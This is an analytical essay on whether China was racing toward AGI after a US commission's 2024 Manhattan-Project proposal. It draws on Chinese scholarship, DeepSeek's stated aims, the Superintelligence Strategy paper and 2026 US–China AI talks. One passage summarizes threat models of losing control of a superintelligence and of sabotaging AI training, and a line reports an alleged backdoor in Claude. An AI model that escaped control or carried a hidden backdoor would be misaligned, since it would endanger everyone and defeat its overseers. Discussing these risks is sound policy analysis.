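Zhu's goal may differ from the commission's. According to a translator's note to Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, the Chinese term he uses, 通用人工智能, can mean AGI, but Chinese writers usually use it to mean broadly capable AI. But in that interview, from January 2025, Zhu set three demanding tests: the system must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions based on values.

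Zhu also said that Americans dominate the story told about AI, in which only huge amounts of data, computing power and chips can produce general AI. As a result, he said, people elsewhere lose confidence and investment flows to the United States. He wants China to build powerful research teams but to follow a different method, which he calls "small data, big tasks". He did not mention the commission, but his advice implies that China should not respond to an American crash program by copying it.

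A paper by two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences came closer to a direct reply, although it was about Stargate, the data-center venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* (Li and Yang, 2025), commissioned by the Ministry of Science and Technology, described Stargate as a way to speed up AGI and secure America's place as the technological hegemon. It recommended more Chinese research funding, closer cooperation between companies and universities, and efforts to bring talent home from abroad. As in the December article, Li and Yang complained about American dominance and then asked for more state effort in China.

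The comparison between the two systems has since become more explicit. In October 2026 the Trump administration created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, with members from intelligence, trade and defense research who report directly to the president. Mei Yang (2026), in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*, wrote that it resembled the cross-ministry task forces that Beijing often uses to run its priorities.

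Other scholars would rather China stayed out of such a contest. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University expects "symbiotic competition" (共生性竞争), in which shared supply chains, common dangers and ties between researchers keep the rivalry from becoming pure confrontation. Although Lu and Cai Yue write about hegemony, they want the two governments to set up a crisis hotline and agree on limits for autonomous weapons. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University, is the most skeptical about AGI itself. *China’s AI Strategy* summarizes him in English as likening the American pursuit of AGI to a quest for divine enlightenment and arguing that China does better to build specialized systems that cover their costs and to win over developing countries with open models.

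## Was China racing to AGI, and would the proposal provoke a race?

No public evidence shows that the Chinese government had a program to build AGI in 2024, although at least one Chinese company and one state-backed institute had made AGI their goal. Congress never created the proposed American program, so it is harder to say whether it would have provoked a Chinese one. Since 2024, both governments have moved to tighten their controls on AI technology while holding talks on its dangers, and the American lead in AI seems to have shrunk a little.

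### Helberg's claim and its critics

Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, challenged that claim the same day in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), a post in his newsletter Obsolete. He had looked for evidence in the commission's 793-page report, and wrote that it mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely did not claim that China wasn't racing, but he asked why, if the commission had solid evidence that it was, the report didn't include it.

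The commissioners had also received classified briefings, so they may have known things they could not publish. If so, Helberg was asking the public to take a very large claim on trust. He did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

Lovely also found technical errors. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and mixes up ChatGPT and the models that run it. It calls OpenAI "a closed model", though OpenAI is a company. These mistakes suggest that nobody who knew the technology well had checked the draft. They are weak evidence that the report is wrong about China's plans, since a person can confuse product names and still be right about a rival.

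Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence then showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. The comparison is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't establish whether Helberg was wrong.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, went further in a comment that Lovely reprinted in full, writing that "there is no Chinese Manhattan Project". Gwern relied on Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcaster who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science. Hsu had met investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing, and reported no interest in an AI arms race. He said Chinese science rewarded safe, incremental work, though scientists could do excellent work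 once the government set a clear target. By this account, nobody would spend a billion dollars on training one model without enthusiastic approval from the top leadership, which was more worried about chips, Taiwan and demographics. The Chinese expected to let the Americans go first, then copy the results and sell them more cheaply.

Hsu's report deserves some weight because it went against his usual enthusiasm for Chinese science, but it is a secondhand account of private conversations. Two months later DeepSeek released R1, which fits the prediction that China would catch up cheaply but not the description of researchers waiting for orders.

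### What China was aiming at

Lovely's own evidence about China's aims came mainly from the State Council's 2017 AI plan. The plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the country's AI industry by 2030, which he put at about $190 billion in today's money. Statista, a data company, forecast a Chinese market of $155 billion and an American one of $224 billion for 2030. Lovely concluded that China had ordinary industrial ambitions. That is a fair reading of the plan, but it was published five years before ChatGPT was released, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024.

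There is better evidence in the official summary of an April 2023 meeting, at which the Politburo told officials to pay attention to developing 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or broadly capable AI. If the leaders meant AGI, this would have supported Helberg more strongly than anything the commission printed. But ChatGPT had come out only five months earlier, and the leaders may well have been thinking of systems like it.

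Lu Chuanying of Tongji University compares the two countries' approaches in an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University. Lu writes that China's strategy documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". In Lu's account, Washington treats AGI as the final goal and relies on a few companies to keep improving their models. Beijing instead builds computing networks and data systems, opens up factories and public services to AI, and expects general ability to accumulate through use. Lu sees a risk that the Americans could get stuck on one technical route, while China's approach is hard to coordinate and the Chinese can't predict when breakthroughs will come.

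This fits the "AI+" initiative and the January 2026 measures on AI in manufacturing, which Lu cites. But Lu dates the American groundwork for AGI to a 2016 Obama administration report that expected general AI to be decades away. Helberg's case has the same flaw because it treats policies on AI in general as evidence of a drive for AGI. Lu also calls China's policy a "pathway toward AGI", so the absence of the term "AGI" doesn't settle whether China was racing to build it. A government that wanted AGI could pay for chips, data centers and talent without mentioning AGI.

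Chinese companies have been much more open about pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the hedge fund High-Flyer announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and a month later it set up DeepSeek under Liang Wenfeng, according to Fortune (2025). The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) noted that Liang called AGI the company's ultimate goal in two interviews with the Chinese technology publication 36Kr. So Helberg could have named DeepSeek as a serious Chinese competitor with the aim he described.

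Liang explained his plans at length to investors in May 2026. Li Lei and Wen Menghua obtained a transcript for *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026), and one of DeepSeek's institutional investors told them it was genuine. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅) published a version with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that software had transcribed the recording, possibly with errors.

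According to the transcript, DeepSeek works only on the "main line" to AGI and treats its consumer and business products as by-products. Liang said models had already learned to reason before answering and were learning to act as agents. He expected them to learn continually from experience next, then develop their own successors, and only after that control robots. He said that a company trying to keep the profits of AI to itself would be abandoned by history, and that restraint improved DeepSeek's chances of reaching AGI. His view is nearly the opposite of the commission's idea that the winner collects the benefits for decades.

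Tang Jie, who co-founded the Chinese AI company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), has also spoken publicly about AGI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) wrote that both men emphasized long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

A company can pursue AGI without being part of a state program, as OpenAI had for years before the commission asked Congress to pursue it. The distinction is less sharp in China, where the party can direct private companies, and recent investment has weakened it further. DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's money until 2026, when its first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. Liang put in 20 billion himself, but a national AI investment fund also took part, according to a Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China. The Chinese state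 now has a stake in a company that says it is building AGI. In 2024, the clearest case of state support was a single institute, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which fell far short of a wartime crash program.

China's distribution of chips also counts against a secret race. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript, Liang said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, a twentieth of the computing power available to its American rivals. American export controls limit how many advanced chips China gets, but Beijing can influence who receives them. A government that had spent two years concentrating its resources on AGI would probably have given its best-known AGI company more chips.

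Government records from 2023 and 2024 could settle whether China was racing to AGI. A Politburo or science ministry directive that set AGI as a goal, with a deadline and a budget, would prove Helberg right. So would procurement records of the state buying advanced chips in bulk for one or two laboratories. If the same records showed the money going to factories, hospitals and city governments, Lu's account would look much stronger.

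### Whether a national program would secure a lead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, explain how a small head start could become a lasting lead, which the commission's first-mover argument did not. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A country that began a year before its rival could then be many years ahead, and might stay ahead indefinitely.

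"Superintelligence Strategy" argues against the program that the commission proposed because China would have good reason to stop it. If the United States built a superintelligence and controlled it, China would be at its mercy. If the United States lost control of it, China would be in danger along with everyone else. Beijing could start with espionage, then have insiders or hackers covertly sabotage the training, and then openly attack the cooling or power supply of data centers. In the extreme case, it could bomb the data centers. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says that a Manhattan Project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce".

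The program that Hendrycks and colleagues criticize differs somewhat from the one the commission proposed. They describe a desert compound, easy to spot by satellite, where the government gathers chips and top researchers. The commission wanted contracts with several companies and did not propose a site. Spreading the work out would make it harder to attack, though large commercial data centers are also visible and fragile. They also write that corporations are already running several "AI Manhattan Projects". If the capability itself threatens China, these projects should provoke sabotage too, and a program funded by Congress would mainly add an open declaration of intent.

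History offers only limited support for the prediction of sabotage. The paper points out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but Washington held back and China built its bomb. The Soviet Union responded to the original Manhattan Project by spying on it and building its own bomb. Judging by these cases, a rival is more likely to copy an American AGI program than to attack it.

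Gwern also expected imitation. In the same comment, Gwern granted that the United States might well reach AGI a year or two before China, and asked what it would do with that lead. It could hack Chinese AI programs, threaten air strikes, sell Beijing a license, or just enjoy fast economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. If Washington is unwilling to use force and China soon catches up, the United States gains little from getting there first.

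Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that a year could be enough. Much therefore depends on how fast AI research goes once AI does it. The best evidence would be AI companies' internal records of how much their systems speed up research. Another test is whether the leader's advantage grows from one generation of models to the next, and so far it doesn't seem to have. In April 2024 Alibaba's chairman put Chinese firms at least two years behind, and in May 2026 Liang estimated that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind. These are two executives' guesses, and the paper's feedback loop requires fully autonomous AI research, but the lead the commission wanted to extend has so far been hard to keep.

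### Talks and restrictions in 2026

Qi Haotian, writing about military AI in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, expects each side to see the other's new systems as pressure and spend more to keep up, a less dramatic outcome than sabotage. As a result, both may "win the race but lose security". Qi adds that both countries hope AI will change the balance in their favor, not just protect what they already have.

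The two governments have at least been talking. The AI dialogue Trump and Xi agreed on in May 2026 is the first official one since the Geneva meeting two years earlier. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that chip export controls were not part of the talks. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that a first dialogue had taken place as part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi and Trump then approved a safety channel at the White House, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

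As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

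The two presidents went a little further in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). This extends to other military action the principle of human control that Xi and Joe Biden had agreed on for nuclear weapons two years earlier. It doesn't limit how capable either country's AI may become. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

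Beijing has kept negotiating while Washington openly tries to stay ahead, so a race and a safety dialogue can evidently go on at the same time. This counts somewhat against the bleakest reading of *Superintelligence Strategy*. No Chinese sabotage of an American AI project seems to have come to light either, though the quieter kinds might never be discovered.

The distillation dispute bears more directly on whether a lead can last. It began after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and American officials accused the company of distilling American models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* is a full translation of the reply in which China's Ministry of Commerce complained of AI hegemony. The ministry denied the charge and pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. It also said that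 many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

Both accounts suggest that a large American lead would be hard to keep. If the Americans are right, a company gives up part of that lead whenever it sells access to its best model. If the ministry is right, Chinese companies can catch up by themselves. The difference matters because a company that learns mainly from a rival's outputs will find it hard to overtake that rival. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese development said it was one factor among several. Logs of the queries that Chinese companies sent to American models, together with the companies' own training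 records, could show who is right. A secret government AGI would be much harder to distill, since outsiders could not query it.

China has also begun to guard its own technology. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies could still offer access through websites and apps, and technology already released as open source would be exempt. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls are far from a crash program, but they are in tension with Beijing's complaints about American restrictions, and they would give officials a legal way to withhold a future system they considered too valuable to share.

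Xiao Qian warned in August that the two countries' measures could turn into a cycle of escalation. Xiao mentioned American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots, and Alibaba's ban on using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database reported a backdoor in it. These disputes concern particular products and companies, and none arose from the commission's 2024 report.

Events like these can't show what effect the commission's recommendation had. Chinese officials had already faced American chip controls for two years when the commission published its report. By March 2025, the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, had also said that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project" (quoted in Nolan 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). Stargate, the Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force were all more concrete than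 the commission's proposal, which Congress ignored. China may have reacted to any of these, or to DeepSeek's success.

Showing that the commission's proposal had its own effect would require Chinese government documents from late 2024 and 2025, such as an intelligence assessment of the report or a funding request that cited it. These may well exist, since the science ministry commissioned a study of Stargate that ended with a request for more research money. Budgets would be weaker evidence. If Chinese spending on AGI started to climb before November 2024, the proposal could not have caused the rise, but a later increase could have many other causes.
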